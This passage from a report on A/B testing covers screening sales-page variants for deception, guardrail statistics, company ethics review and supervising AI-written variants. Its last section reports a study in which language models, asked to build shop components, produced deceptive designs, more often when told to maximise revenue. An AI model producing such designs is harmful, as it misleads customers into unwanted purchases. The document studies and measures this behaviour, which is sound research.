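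The best mix of offers depended on the newspaper's goal. Miller and colleagues used readers' past browsing to predict which offer would work best for each reader. The newspaper should have offered auto-renewal to 11% of readers to get the most subscribers after the trial, but to 79% to get the most revenue. Miller and colleagues think automatic cancellation may serve the newspaper better in the long run, because more subscribers mean a wider reach and more advertising income. They may be right, but after 20 months auto-renewal was still slightly ahead on subscription revenue, and many of the subscribers paying through auto-renewal were hardly reading the newspaper.

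## Screening variants for deception before users see them

Refund requests and surveys reveal unintended sign-ups only after they happen. A company can stop many misleading variants by having someone review each one before any visitor sees it. The reviewer should not have a sign-up target, because Amazon's experience suggests that managers with such a target will find it hard to give up a confusing page.

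### Five checks on a proposed variant

The reviewer first lists every claim on the page, including those implied by a timer, picture or button label, and finds the record that supports each one. "Only 3 left" needs a stock count, and "our most popular plan" needs sales figures. Any claim that nobody can support is removed from the page.

Next, the reviewer tries both accepting and declining to compare the effort each takes, counting the clicks, screens and forced waits and noting differences in the size and colour of the buttons. Some differences are unavoidable, since a buyer has to enter a card number and someone who leaves does not. But a choice such as whether to allow tracking could take one click either way, so any difference there needs a good reason.

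A comprehension test then shows whether people understand what they are agreeing to. The company recruits perhaps 200 outsiders, randomly shows each one either the current page or the variant, and gives them an ordinary task, such as getting access to an article. Afterwards it hides the page and asks what they agreed to, what it will cost, and what happens if they do nothing. The task matters because people told to study a page read more of it than a customer in a hurry. Even with a realistic task, paid participants probably read more carefully than customers, so a bad result is more informative than a good one.

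A test of this size can detect only large drops in understanding. In the earlier example of 20 small changes to a page, no single change lowered the share of people who noticed the renewal by more than 2.4 percentage points. By the 16σ²/δ² rule, detecting a drop of that size would take about 4,400 people per version. A fixed minimum works better. If the company requires at least 75% of people to notice the renewal, the page falls below that minimum after three changes, and even a small test would reveal the problem long before the twentieth.

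The company should also run the comprehension test with people who are more likely to struggle, such as those reading in a second language. It should report their results separately, because a problem in a small group may not show up in the overall figure.

Finally, the reviewer asks whether the lift would remain if every visitor fully understood the offer. A safe way to find out is to run the live test with the same plain sentence added to both pages, such as "You will pay $10 a month from 1 June unless you cancel". If the variant still wins, its advantage probably doesn't depend on people missing the renewal. This check will not catch obstruction, because someone can understand a refusal process that takes five screens and still give in.

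Reviewers will sometimes disagree. *On the Suitability of LLM-Driven Agents for Dark Pattern Audits* (Sun, Vekaria and Nithyanand, 2026) describes a two-step method for deciding whether a design is a dark pattern. The reviewer asks whether the design violates what a user could reasonably expect and, if it does, identifies how it harms the user. Two people who applied this method separately to 20 websites had an agreement score (Cohen's kappa) of 52%, where 0% is the agreement expected by chance and 100% is perfect agreement. After discussing their differences, they scored 74% on another 20 sites. A company could likewise have two people review a variant separately before they compare notes.

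### A timer, a decline button and a shorter form

Suppose the team behind the subscription page proposes a variant that adds a countdown to a half-price offer. If the timer restarts when the page reloads, or the half price remains available after the countdown ends, the deadline is false and the variant fails the screening.

The decision is harder if the price really does go up at midnight. Visitors can decline as easily as before, and they can state the price. But if the company repeats the offer every weekend, a visitor who knew that might wait, so the lift might disappear if visitors fully understood the offer. One reviewer might ask the company to mention that the offer will return, while another might object that shops have never had to announce their next sale. The case for caution is stronger if the plan is expensive or hard to cancel, or if many customers are older people, who seem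 especially responsive to timers.

The second variant changes the decline button from "No thanks" to "Continue with limited access". The new label is accurate if non-subscribers can read only five articles a month, and declining still takes one click. But some visitors may think the button starts a cheaper plan. The company can test for this by asking 100 people to refuse the offer and recording how many press the right button and how long they take.

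A label such as "No thanks, I don't care about local news" is easy to understand but shames the visitor. Deciding whether a label explains what people will miss or shames them takes judgement, and it helps to check whether the label describes the product or the person.

The third variant cuts the sign-up form from seven fields to three and drops the confirmation page, which repeated the price and the renewal date. It looks like the safest of the three because it adds no claims and saves people time, so a reviewer who looked only for suspicious features would miss what was removed. Suppose 88 of 100 people can state the terms after using the old form and 71 of 100 after using the new one, a drop of 17 points (95% confidence interval about 6 to 28). The company could keep the shorter form, put the price and renewal date beside the final button, and repeat the comprehension test.

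### What automated screening can do

A language model can write hundreds of variants, some of them deceptive, which is too many for a person to review by hand. Scripts can do the parts of the review that involve counting or looking things up. For example, a script can reload a page to see whether its timer restarts, compare "Only 3 left" with the stock database, and measure the font size of the price.

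Most automated detectors examine one page or screenshot at a time, so they miss deceptive patterns that emerge over several steps, such as a link that leads somewhere unexpected. Sun and colleagues tested whether an AI agent that operates a web browser could find these patterns.

Researchers tested an AI agent, running on OpenAI's GPT-5, on the websites of 456 data brokers, companies that trade in personal information. California law lets people ask these companies what data they hold. The agent had to find the instructions for making a request, open any online form, reveal its fields and identity checks, and stop before submitting it. It then reported whether each of eight dark patterns was present and gave its evidence. Human reviewers had already labelled 100 of the sites.

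The agent judged correctly 71% of the time when given only a description of the task and definitions of the patterns. Telling it to act as an auditor made it find more patterns but also raise more false alarms, and accuracy fell to 64%. Adding worked examples raised accuracy to 84%. Examples with step-by-step reasoning raised it to 87%, though that last gain could be due to chance.

In the best version, 88% of the agent's positive findings were correct, and it found 74% of the patterns that the human reviewers had found. Results for individual patterns varied widely:

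| Dark pattern | Share of the agent's findings that were correct | Share of cases the agent found |
|---|---|---|
| Unnecessary steps | 95.2% | 90.9% |
| Distracting visual elements | 84.0% | 100.0% |
| Conflicting information | 95.7% | 71.0% |
| Instructions scattered over many pages | 61.5% | 72.7% |
| Hidden information | 85.0% | 40.5% |

The low figure for hidden information is a serious weakness when screening sales pages, because hiding information was among the most effective tactics in Luguri and Strahilevitz's experiments.

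These figures also leave out sites where the agent did not finish the task. It finished on 87% of the labelled sites and 79% of the others, although its browser software reported completion rates of 95% and 89%. If the unfinished sites had as many dark patterns as the rest, the agent found about 65% of the patterns on the labelled sites, not 74%. Crashes, timeouts and similar faults caused about a quarter of the failures, CAPTCHAs and other security barriers caused another quarter, and forms that the agent did not fully open caused nearly a quarter.

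A company screening its own pages could switch off the security barriers, and models newer than GPT-5 would probably miss less. But the agent's scores may overstate its accuracy, because many of the worked examples in its instructions came from the same 100 sites it was scored on. The other 356 sites had no human labels to check its answers against.

An audit cost about $0.52 per site, so a company could afford to audit every variant. Sun and colleagues recommend using such agents for triage and having people decide the borderline cases. Because the agent missed more than half of the hidden information, people should also check a sample of the pages it passes.

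### Reviewing the experiment itself

A team also has to decide who will see a variant, what those people will know about the test, and what would make the team stop it. *The Ethics of Online Controlled Experiments* (Polonioli et al., 2023) proposes an "A/B Test Card", a short document in which a team answers 15 questions about a test.

One question requires the experimenter to state the hypothesis and, where possible, explain why the change should work. This could expose a deceptive variant before it reaches a reviewer, since few people would want to write "sign-ups will rise because fewer visitors will see the renewal notice".

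Polonioli and co-authors generally prefer explicit consent. If that is impractical and the risk is minimal, they accept either consent through the terms of service, with a way to opt out at any time, or telling people afterwards. Either would probably be enough for a new button colour, but neither would justify a misleading page, because people who do not know about a deception have not agreed to it. A team can test how well a trick works on paid volunteers with an imaginary product, as Luguri and Strahilevitz did.

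Polonioli and co-authors would also exclude vulnerable people from experiments, as clinical trials do. This protects them during the test, but the company may then release the winning variant to everyone, including the people it excluded. The comprehension test, where nobody can lose money, therefore needs to include them. The reviewer should also apply the five checks to the existing page, since half the visitors in a typical test will see it.

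The team should agree before the test starts on who can stop it and what evidence would justify stopping it, because this is harder to settle once a variant is bringing in money. Polonioli and co-authors recommend regular check-ins and "ethics-based guardrail metrics", which track how users are faring. They also advise reconsidering a test before extending it, because circumstances change. For instance, showing people more political posts matters more as an election approaches.

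Kohavi (2023) is less worried, writing in *Can I A/B Test That?* that people rarely propose website changes that could cause material harm, and that "industry standards" and strongly held beliefs are poor reasons not to test something. He is probably right about most proposals, and answering 15 questions about every colour change would waste a lot of time. But "reserve and continue" would not have looked harmful either. A reasonable compromise is to require the five checks whenever a variant changes a price, the terms or the way to decline, and to let other small changes through quickly.

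### The Facebook emotional contagion study

The best-known dispute over consent to an online experiment concerns a study that Facebook ran for one week in January 2012. Adam Kramer of Facebook and two researchers linked to Cornell University, Jamie Guillory and Jeffrey Hancock, tested whether emotions spread between people online. They altered the News Feed, the main page of friends' posts, for 689,003 people. They showed some people fewer posts with positive words and others fewer with negative words, and removed posts at random for control groups.

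When people saw fewer positive posts, their own posts became slightly less positive. The share of positive words fell by 0.1 percentage points, or one word in a thousand, and the share of negative words rose by 0.04 points. Hiding negative posts had a similarly small effect in the opposite direction.

The paper, published in *PNAS* in June 2014, said that users had given informed consent by accepting Facebook's Data Use Policy when they joined. Cornell's ethics board had decided that the project fell outside its remit because Facebook had run the experiment for internal purposes. After public criticism, the journal's editor-in-chief published *Editorial Expression of Concern and Correction* (Verma, 2014). It notes that Facebook, as a private company, did not have to follow the federal rules on research with human subjects, but calls it "a matter of concern" that users may not have had a proper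 chance to consent or opt out.

The tiny average effects are some reassurance, but the experiment could not show whether a week of gloomier posts had harmed a few people who were already depressed. It counted words rather than measuring how anyone felt, and the only condition for inclusion given in the paper was viewing Facebook in English.

Facebook might have learned much the same thing less intrusively. *Bit by Bit*, a book about social research, suggests looking for a natural experiment, in which outside events change what people see. In *Research at Facebook*, Schroepfer (2014), then the company's chief technology officer, accepted that it should have considered methods other than an experiment. Similarly, a company that suspects people misunderstand the renewal terms on its sales page can read its support messages before it tests anything on customers.

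### How companies review their own research

In October 2014, Facebook introduced stricter review for research on particular groups, such as people of a certain age, and on deeply personal subjects, such as emotions. Schroepfer announced training for new engineers and a panel of senior researchers, engineers, lawyers, and privacy and policy staff. A commentator at the Petrie-Flom Center (2014), a health law centre at Harvard, asked whether the lawyers and policy staff had any training in research ethics and whether researchers could appeal if the panel turned them down.

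By 2016 Facebook's review process was more detailed. Jackman (2016), in *Research review at Facebook*, says that every proposal went to a research lead with ethics training, who could send it to a group of five experts. Research sent to the group could begin only when all five agreed that the benefits were clear and that the researchers had dealt with the risks. All five were Facebook employees, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *W&L Law Review Publishes First-ever Disclosure of Facebook Internal Review Process*. Microsoft Research also built its own ethics review system, which Tsai (2015), in *Disrupting IRB*, describes as customised for web researchers.

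Facebook's rules are a poor model for catching dark patterns, although they would probably have sent the emotional contagion study to the review group. Research leads could quickly approve "standard product improvements", and Jackman's example is a change to the size or colour of a button. Many designs that cause unintended sign-ups, including Amazon's large orange button, involve this kind of change. Reviewers of sales pages have to consider how a change affects people's understanding and choices, even if it seems trivial.

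Polonioli and co-authors recommend review boards with both internal and external members. To avoid long delays, they would let the internal members approve a test on their own if they all agree and the external members take too long or do not cooperate. This is practical, but it weakens the board when everyone inside the company wants the test to go ahead, which is when the board is most needed. The company could at least publish how many tests were approved this way.

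### Whether people object to the test or to what it tests

Some researchers think the criticism of company experiments is partly irrational. *Objecting to experiments that compare two unobjectionable policies or treatments* (Meyer, Heck and colleagues, 2019) reports 16 studies with 5,873 participants. In one, a hospital director wants to reduce infections by reminding doctors of safety steps. On a 5-point scale of appropriateness, people rated printing the steps on badges at 3.9, putting them on posters at 4.4, and running an experiment to find out which worked better at 2.7.

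In the four experiments where Meyer and colleagues categorised participants' comments, 18% of those who read about a test complained that patients had not agreed to it or been told about it. Fewer than 1% of those who read about a single policy made the same complaint, although those patients had no more say. The researchers argue that if neither option is objectionable or clearly better, testing both is no worse than imposing one on everybody.

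Dietvorst, Mislavsky and Simonsohn (2019) offer a simpler explanation in *Experimentation Aversion*. Suppose 30% of people cannot eat a dessert containing dairy and a different 30% cannot eat one containing peanuts. Each dessert is unacceptable to 30% of people, but an experiment that assigns the two at random is unacceptable to 60%, even if nobody objects to experiments. They reanalysed seven of the nine scenarios by estimating how each person would have rated the option they liked less. The average rating was 3.48 for the experiments and an estimated 3.44 for the less-liked options, so the aversion to experiments disappeared.

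In *Objecting to experiments even while approving of the policies or treatments*, Heck, Chabris and colleagues (2020) asked 1,955 people to rate two policies and an experiment comparing them. In four of five scenarios, the experiment scored lower on average than participants' less-preferred policy. About 24% of participants objected to the experiment but to neither policy, while 37% ranked the experiment as the best option. The aversion to experiments therefore seems real, but many people do not share it.

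If a new sign-up form turns out to confuse people, testing it on half the visitors first will have exposed fewer of them to it than releasing it to everyone. This is a good answer to anyone who thinks a company may redesign the form for everyone but must not run the test first.

Meyer's argument for A/B testing does not excuse testing a misleading page, because showing that page to everyone would also be unacceptable. She accepts this limit, and told the American Marketing Association that the bounds of A/B testing are much like those of business ethics, which rule out false advertising. Her argument covers the Facebook study only if it would have been acceptable to hide happy posts from all users. Dietvorst and colleagues think people objected to the study because of what Facebook did to the News Feed. Esade's *Why do people hate corporate experiments?* advises companies to tell users about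 their tests and make sure that no version harms them.

The hospital director runs the test to find out which reminder prevents more infections, so future patients benefit from the answer. But a company that judges a test by conversion rate finds out which sales page sells more, and its customers benefit only if that page is also better for them.

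## Setting limits on harm and running tests large enough to detect it

Screening will miss some misleading variants, so a company also needs limits on harm in the live test. It can set those limits using guardrail metrics, but they work only if enough people take part to show whether a variant has exceeded them.

### Choosing guardrail metrics

For a subscription page, the most useful guardrail metrics measure what people do when they discover a purchase they did not want. Checking which subscribers are not using the product helps to find people who have not yet discovered such a purchase.

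| Guardrail metric | When the signal arrives | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Support contacts | Within days | Most are about something else |
| Complaints | Within days or weeks | Many unhappy customers never complain |
| Refund requests | After the first charge | Misses people who have not noticed the charge |
| Cancellations | After the trial or first charge | Fall if cancelling becomes harder |
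| Non-use | After a few weeks | Some willing subscribers rarely use the product |

A company can improve some of these numbers by treating people worse. For example, hiding the phone number reduces support contacts. The help pages and the cancellation process should therefore stay the same for both versions during the test.

As with the success measure, the team should count events per visitor, not per subscriber. A good page will bring in a few more refund requests because it brings in more subscribers, so the limit has to allow for them.

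A test needs far fewer visitors when its metric is close to the harm. In the earlier example, 83 of page A's 70,000 visitors asked for a refund, compared with 167 of page B's. About 15,000 visitors per version would be enough to detect that difference, but refund requests take up to 60 days to arrive.

Support contacts arrive sooner but are harder to interpret. Suppose 350 of A's visitors (0.50%) contact support. If one in six of B's 210 extra unintended subscribers also contacts support, B's total is 385 (0.55%).

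### Why "no significant harm" is weak evidence

The difference of 35 contacts has a standard error of about 27, which gives a z-score of 1.3. The team only wants to know whether contacts rose, so it can use a one-sided test, which needs a z-score of 1.645 at the 5% level. The result is below that, so a typical dashboard would show no significant harm. But the 95% confidence interval runs from 18 fewer contacts to 88 more, which includes a rise of 25%.

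The number of visitors needed per version is:

n = (z_α + z_β)² × ( p_A(1 − p_A) + p_B(1 − p_B) ) / δ²

The rates on the two pages are p_A and p_B, and δ is the difference between them. For a one-sided 5% test with 80% power, z_α is 1.645 and z_β is 0.842. Schultzberg (2026), in *Nobody Puts Bonferroni in a Corner*, gives the two-sided version, which leads to the rule of thumb of 16σ²/δ². For support contacts:

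n = 6.18 × 0.01044 / 0.0005² ≈ 258,000

The test therefore needs about 260,000 visitors per version, nearly four times as many as the conversion test had. A site with 140,000 visitors every two weeks would need more than seven weeks. With only 70,000 per version, the test would detect the rise about 36% of the time.

Some companies reduce the number of people they need in a test with CUPED, a technique that uses data from before the experiment to remove some of the noise. Rydberg (2026), in *42% of Spotify experiments get rolled back. That's the point*, puts the reduction at around 50%. CUPED helps much less on a sign-up page, because the company knows little about first-time visitors.

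### The non-inferiority test

A non-inferiority test reverses the burden of proof. The team chooses a margin Δ, the largest rise in support contacts it will accept, and assumes that the variant is at least that bad until the data show otherwise. *Non-inferiority testing* (2021) sets out the hypotheses for metrics where high values are bad, such as customer service tickets:

- null hypothesis: p_B − p_A ≥ Δ
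- alternative hypothesis: p_B − p_A < Δ

The variant passes if the measured difference plus 1.645 standard errors is below the margin, Δ. If Δ is 0.05 percentage points and each version has 70,000 visitors, the variant would fail even with a measured difference of zero, because 1.645 standard errors would be 0.062 points.

The next table compares the two approaches. The harmful variant raises contacts from 0.50% to 0.55%, and the harmless one leaves them at 0.50%.

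| Visitors per version | Harmful variant passes "no significant harm" | Harmful variant passes non-inferiority | Harmless variant passes non-inferiority |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7,000 | 89% | 5% | 11% |
| 70,000 | 64% | 5% | 37% |
| 260,000 | 20% | 5% | 82% |

Under the "no significant harm" rule, a team can get a harmful variant through by running a small test. Alcain, Kang and colleagues (2026) say in *Neutral Is Not Free* that most experimentation platforms still use this kind of rule for "neutral launches", changes meant to leave users' behaviour unchanged. Under non-inferiority, even a harmless variant will probably fail a small test, so running one mostly hurts the team that ran it.

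Alcain and colleagues, who work at Meta, propose a score that also takes account of how bad the harm might be:

expected loss = s × φ(m/s) − m × Φ(−m/s)

Here m is the measured effect, with harm counted as negative, and s is its standard error. φ and Φ are the density and cumulative probability of the standard normal distribution. If two tests, one with 70,000 people per version and one with 7,000, both find no difference in support contacts, the chance of harm is 50% in each. But the expected loss is about 11 extra contacts per 70,000 visitors for the larger test and about 33 for the smaller one, because the smaller test rules out large harms less firmly.

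They tried the score on 17 past experiments. A committee of experts at Meta had launched 14 of the tested changes and blocked three. Blocking any change with an expected loss above 1% reproduced all 17 decisions. When they checked each decision without using it to set the threshold, the score matched all 14 launches and two of the three blocks. The probability of harm alone did equally well, because the 17 experiments were similarly precise. These results show that the score can reproduce the committee's decisions, but they don't show that those decisions were good for users.

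### Setting the margin

Stitch Fix's *Suffering from a Non-inferiority Complex?* (2019) recommends using both statistics and judgement to choose a margin. It cites clinical-trial guidance that the margin should be the smallest difference that would matter in practice. Spotify's *What is a Non-inferiority Margin?* lists three considerations: how important the metric is to the business, what a change in it means for users, and how small a margin the test can confirm. It also advises using the same margins for every experiment on a shared part of the product, so that nobody picks one after seeing the results.

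Basing the limit on harm on the available traffic can allow too much harm. With 70,000 visitors per version, the smallest margin the team could confirm with 80% power is 0.094 percentage points, a 19% rise in support contacts. The 19% reflects only what two weeks of traffic can rule out, and nothing about users makes a rise that large acceptable. A team in this position should run a longer test or use a more sensitive metric, such as the survey of new subscribers.

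The margin is also easier to judge as a number of people. A rise of 0.05 percentage points, which sounds negligible, is 35 more support contacts per 70,000 visitors. If only one in six unintended subscribers contacts support, those 35 contacts represent 210 people paying for something they did not mean to buy.

A margin on each launch does not limit the total harm from many launches. Twenty launches that each raised support contacts by 3%, within a 10% margin, would together raise them by 81%. A holdout would reveal the rise. Alcain and colleagues describe a related problem in which teams keep revising a change until a version passes by luck.

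### Spotify's launch rule

A team with several metrics needs to decide in advance how they will combine into one decision. Schultzberg, Ankargren and Frånberg (2024), in *Risk-aware product decisions in A/B tests with multiple metrics*, describe the rule at Spotify, the music streaming company. Its platform recommends launching a change only if:

- at least one success metric improves significantly
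- every guardrail metric passes its non-inferiority test
- no metric gets significantly worse
- the experiment passes its quality checks, such as whether the groups are the expected sizes

Each additional success metric gives a useless change another chance to appear successful by chance. Spotify therefore tests each of its S success metrics at a significance level of α/S, where α is the overall level. Guardrails don't need this correction because a change has to pass all of them, so adding one can only make it harder to launch.

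Guardrails cause the opposite problem, in which a good change fails by bad luck. If ten guardrails are independent and each test has 80% power, a harmless change passes them all only 0.8¹⁰, or 11%, of the time. To keep the overall chance of missing a good change below β with G guardrails, Spotify designs each test for a power of at least:

1 − β/(G + 1)

The added 1 is for the success metrics as a group. The last two conditions in the rule can also block a good change by chance, so the full version requires slightly more power. In simulations with five success metrics and five guardrails, all independent, a good change passed the full rule 26% of the time without corrections and 86% with them.

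The corrections require large samples when harms are rare. In the 1,296 Spotify experiments that Schultzberg analysed, the median number of guardrails was four. If the subscription team used four, each test would need 96% power, and the support-contact guardrail would need about 459,000 visitors per version, which would take the site about 13 weeks. Schultzberg and colleagues say that experimenters hesitate to add guardrails that need very large samples. They point out that if a team still considers those metrics when it decides, leaving them out of the calculation only hides the risk.

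One argument for the rule does not fit misleading pages. Schultzberg writes that if a change really improves a success metric, launching it is correct even if it wrongly passed a guardrail. But page B really does increase sign-ups, and launching it would still harm people. The rule doesn't depend on this argument, because a variant that worsens any guardrail by the full margin has at most a 5% chance of passing that guardrail, and therefore at most a 5% chance of launching.

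Spotify does not expect every team to start with the full rule. Schultzberg says in the guide *Better Product Decisions with Guardrail Metrics* (updated May 2026) that new teams commonly begin by checking only for evidence of harm, and that almost all use non-inferiority tests within a year. This is a sensible way to get teams to use guardrails at all, but the weaker check is a bad choice for experiments on price or renewal pages.

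Rydberg describes Spotify's practice in July 2026. The platform automatically applies some guardrails to every experiment, such as app stability, and others for the part of the product under test, so a team can't leave them out. Rydberg says Spotify rolls back 42% of experiments after guardrails detect a problem, but elsewhere in the article the 42% includes changes that only failed to improve their target. The figure therefore doesn't measure how often guardrails detect harm.

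### Airbnb's escalation system

Airbnb's system sends doubtful changes to people for review. According to InfoQ's *Airbnb* (2021), a change needs a review if it fails any of three checks:

- The impact guardrail flags a change that worsens a metric by more than a threshold t.
- The power guardrail requires the standard error to be below a fraction of t, such as 0.8t, so that a team cannot pass by running a tiny test.
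- A third guardrail flags any statistically significant decline, however small, in especially sensitive metrics such as revenue.

If t were a 10% rise in support contacts, or 0.05 percentage points, the subscription test would satisfy the power guardrail with about 62,000 visitors per version. With 70,000, the measured rise would exceed the threshold about half the time for a variant that truly raised contacts by 10%, and about 9% of the time for a harmless one. Airbnb's approach needs much less traffic than a non-inferiority test, but it misses about half of the variants whose true harm equals the threshold.

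Airbnb allows a larger t for experiments with fewer users, so that they do not take much longer than others. This is practical, but a larger harm to each person can then go unnoticed in a test on a small group.

The system flagged about 25 experiments a month, and Airbnb stopped about five after review. The other 20 may have been false alarms or acceptable trade-offs, or the reviewers may have been too lenient. The reviewers come from the teams whose metrics the change affects. If no team is responsible for refunds or complaints, no reviewer has a reason to defend the customers involved.

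Automated systems can also leave the final decision to people. *AgentX* (2026) describes AI agents that run experiments on a recommendation system. When a change breaches a guardrail, the system escalates it for human review instead of rejecting it automatically.

### Harm hidden in averages

Suppose all 35 extra support contacts come from a group that makes up a tenth of visitors. The overall rate still rises from 0.50% to 0.55%, but the group's rate doubles from 0.5% to 1.0%. A test on the group alone, with 7,000 visitors per version, would detect the change 96% of the time, compared with 36% for the test on everyone.

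Knowing which group to examine is difficult. If the team checks 20 groups at the 5% level and the comparisons are independent, it has a 64% chance of at least one false alarm when the variant is harmless. Dividing the threshold by 20 reduces this chance to about 5%. The team would then detect a doubling of harm in the affected group 73% of the time, but a 50% rise only 18% of the time.

A reasonable compromise is to name, before the test, three or four groups that are likely to struggle with the page, and to divide the 5% among them. The team can still look at other groups, but it should repeat the test before relying on what it finds there. Otherwise it is p-hacking, which means searching through metrics, dates or subgroups until something looks significant. People can also p-hack to excuse a bad result, for instance by finding a group in which a failed guardrail looks fine.

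LinkedIn, the professional network, has tried to detect uneven effects without choosing groups in advance. Saint-Jacques, Sepehri and colleagues (2020), in *Fairness through Experimentation*, describe how it used the Atkinson index, which economists developed to measure income inequality:

A = 1 − ( mean of x^(1−ε) )^(1/(1−ε)) / ( mean of x )

In this formula, x is each user's value on a metric, such as number of visits, and ε, which cannot be exactly 1, expresses how much the company dislikes inequality. If four users each visit ten times a month, the index is 0. Suppose that after a redesign, two of them visit 16 times and two visit four times. The average is still ten, but with ε at 0.5 the index rises to 0.1. A manager with that value of ε would give up 10% of all visits to make them equal again.

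To find a suitable ε, LinkedIn asked people to imagine running a company in which half the users account for 95% of visits, and to say how many visits they would give up to reduce that share to 70%. It then calculated the index for thousands of experiments. Each month, a team picked out the experiments with the largest effects and discussed them with the people who had run them. Changes with no average effect often helped some users and hurt others. LinkedIn cancelled one such change, a promotion for a feature, because it made engagement more unequal.

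The index works much less well for the harms in this example. When each person either contacts support or does not, every x is 0 or 1, and with ε at 0.5 the formula reduces to A = 1 − p, where p is the overall rate. The index then doesn't show who was affected, so a team still has to compare groups for refunds and support contacts. A harmful change can also increase equality. For example, a misleading page that mainly signs up people who rarely use the site will spread subscriptions more evenly.

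### Why bandits and early stopping miss slow or rare harms

Bandit algorithms send most visitors to the page with the most sign-ups, which leaves few on the other page for comparison. Suppose 140,000 people visit and the bandit shows B to 90% of them. Only 14,000 people see A, so the chance of detecting the rise in support contacts is about 20%, compared with 36% in an ordinary test that splits visitors evenly. The bandit also shows the harmful page to 126,000 people instead of 70,000.

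Bandit tests can also be very small. Google's simulated example ended after 66 days with about 6,600 visitors. If 0.5% of them contacted support, there would be about 33 contacts across both pages.

Even the 20% is only a rough guide, because it is based on a fixed split. *A Statistically Reliable Optimization Framework for Bandit Experiments in Scientific Discovery* (2026) explains that standard tests are not valid for bandit data, since earlier results influence which version later visitors see. One correction in theory works for any bandit and any test, but the paper finds that it can have exceptionally low power with some popular combinations of the two. A simpler remedy is to randomly assign a fixed share of visitors to each page and use only those visitors for the guardrails.

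Early stopping causes a similar shortage of data. *Let Them Peek* (Perini, Garrard and colleagues, 2026) describes a method developed at Meta. From the fifth day, the software calculates the probability that the success metric will end up above the launch threshold, and it stops the test when that probability is very high or very low. On about 2,000 past experiments, the method cut the average length from 14 days to eight, which would let the company run 76% more tests.

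If the subscription test stopped after eight days, it would have about 40,000 visitors per version and a 25% chance of detecting the rise in support contacts. Perini and colleagues know that people often wait for guardrail metrics to stabilise before acting, but treat this as a departure from the design. They recommend that an automated agent enforce the decision to stop, delaying it only if the data fail a quality check agreed in advance.

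They have a good reason to be strict about losing variants, because a team that keeps testing past the software's cutoff for giving up gets extra chances of a lucky win. But they acknowledge that waiting after a win does not increase false positives and only delays the launch. A company could therefore write the wait into the rule and launch a winner only when there is enough data on the guardrail metrics too.

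Stopping a test quickly makes more sense for harm than for success. *YEAST* (Kurennoy, Dodin and colleagues, 2024) describes a test that tracks the running difference between two groups in a measure such as support contacts or revenue, and raises an alarm when the difference crosses a fixed boundary. The team can check after every event without increasing the overall risk of a false alarm, if it sets a maximum number of events beforehand.

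Short checks can find only harms that appear quickly. *How Airbnb safeguards changes in production*, by Lin, Ramasamy and colleagues, describes near-real-time monitoring of the first 24 hours of an experiment, which is long enough to notice a broken payment form. Sigerson and colleagues report that retention is hard to measure in a test of normal length when customers decide whether to renew about once every 30 days.

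### When a guardrail protects revenue from users

Guardrails can also block changes that would help users. In the subscription example, a rule that sign-ups must not fall by more than 2% would probably stop the team from returning from page B to page A, even though both pages have the same number of intended subscribers. Amazon's condition that clearer pages must not reduce sign-ups worked the same way. A guardrail on intended subscribers would protect the legitimate business while still allowing accidental sign-ups to fall.

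A Reuters investigation from November 2025, available on The Pulitzer Prizes' page *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters*, described a limit of this kind at Meta. According to an internal document from February 2025, the team that vetted suspicious advertisers could not take actions that would cost Meta more than 0.15% of its total revenue in the first half of that year, or about $135 million out of $90 billion. The manager in charge wrote, "We have specific revenue guardrails."

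According to another document, Meta earned $3.5 billion every six months from scam adverts with "higher legal risk". If the team had used its whole allowance to remove those adverts, it could have given up about 4% of that income. It could have removed more of them if honest advertisers had taken the empty slots.

Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, said that the 0.15% figure came from a revenue projection and was not a hard limit. He also said that the documents gave a selective view and that user reports of scam adverts had fallen by 58% in 18 months. The manager's message suggests that staff were expected to stay within the figure, whatever its formal status. In December 2025, Reuters reported in a second article that Meta had shelved other measures against scams from China after internal tests indicated that they would work.

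A company has a legitimate reason to limit the cost of enforcement, because automated systems sometimes block honest advertisers. Meta's allowance covered income lost from both honest advertisers and scammers. A limit only on income lost from honest advertisers would have discouraged careless blocking without protecting income from fraud.

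## Supervising optimisers and AI agents that write variants or run experiments

Screening and guardrails work best when a person has written each variant and knows what it is meant to do. Some companies now use software to create variants. Sentient Ascend only recombined parts that people had approved, but a language model can write a claim that customers see before anyone at the company has read it.

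Variants also take less work to write, so teams can test far larger batches, which are more likely to contain a rare trick. The earlier model of selection assumed that new variants are on average no more manipulative than the existing page. That assumption fails if the software learns from results and bases new variants on previous winners. Suppose this raises the average manipulation in new variants by 0.1 percentage points. In the late case with 100 variants, the winner then contains 0.43 points of manipulation instead of 0.33. Even a single variant that the company adopts without a test would contain 0.1 points on average.

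### What language models write when asked for a shop page

Chen, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Deception at Scale*, measured how manipulative the proposals are before any testing begins. They asked four language models (GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok 3 Beta and DeepSeek-V3) to write the code for 15 common parts of a shopping site, such as a basket, a search panel and a membership sign-up form. The prompt told each model to act as an expert web developer and make the component look like one on a real site. It came in three versions:

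- One added nine company goals, such as maximising revenue and the conversion rate.
- One added seven usability rules, such as giving clear feedback and being consistent.
- One added nothing.

Each model produced every component six times under each version, for a total of 1,080. The models also had to explain their design choices. People with backgrounds in interaction design then labelled the deceptive designs, and a label counted in the analysis only if at least two of them agreed on it.

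| Instruction | Components with a deceptive design | Deceptive designs found |
|---|---|---|
| Company goals | 68.3% | 504 |
| Nothing added | 52.5% | 294 |
| Usability rules | 46.7% | 263 |

Overall, 55.8% of the components had at least one deceptive design and 30.6% had two or more. The increase with company goals was statistically significant, but the decrease with usability rules was not. Every banner advertising a deal contained a deceptive design, as did 95.8% of membership sign-up forms and 81.9% of cancellation pages, but only 5.6% of search panels did.

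These percentages depend on a broad definition of deception. Of the 1,061 deceptive designs, 226 were colours meant to provoke a feeling, such as a red button to create urgency. Another 114 involved missing information, such as a sign-up form that did not explain what the company would do with an email address. A real site might explain that elsewhere on the page. Other examples were clearly worse, including sign-up boxes that people could not close and cancellation pages that let people pause a membership but not end it.

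The effect of company goals may also be smaller than it looks, because the annotators used the models' explanations to decide whether a design was deceptive. A model told to maximise sales is more likely to describe a red button as a way to boost sales, even if it would have made the button red anyway. Most of the extra deceptive designs were in the category that includes colour.

Chen and colleagues also compare their results with Mathur and Acar's crawl of existing shopping sites. Social pressure, such as low-stock messages, made up 91% of the dark patterns in the crawl but only 14% of those the language models produced. The models relied more on layout and colour. This is weak evidence that people and models design differently, because the crawler read only text and so would have missed patterns based on layout and colour.

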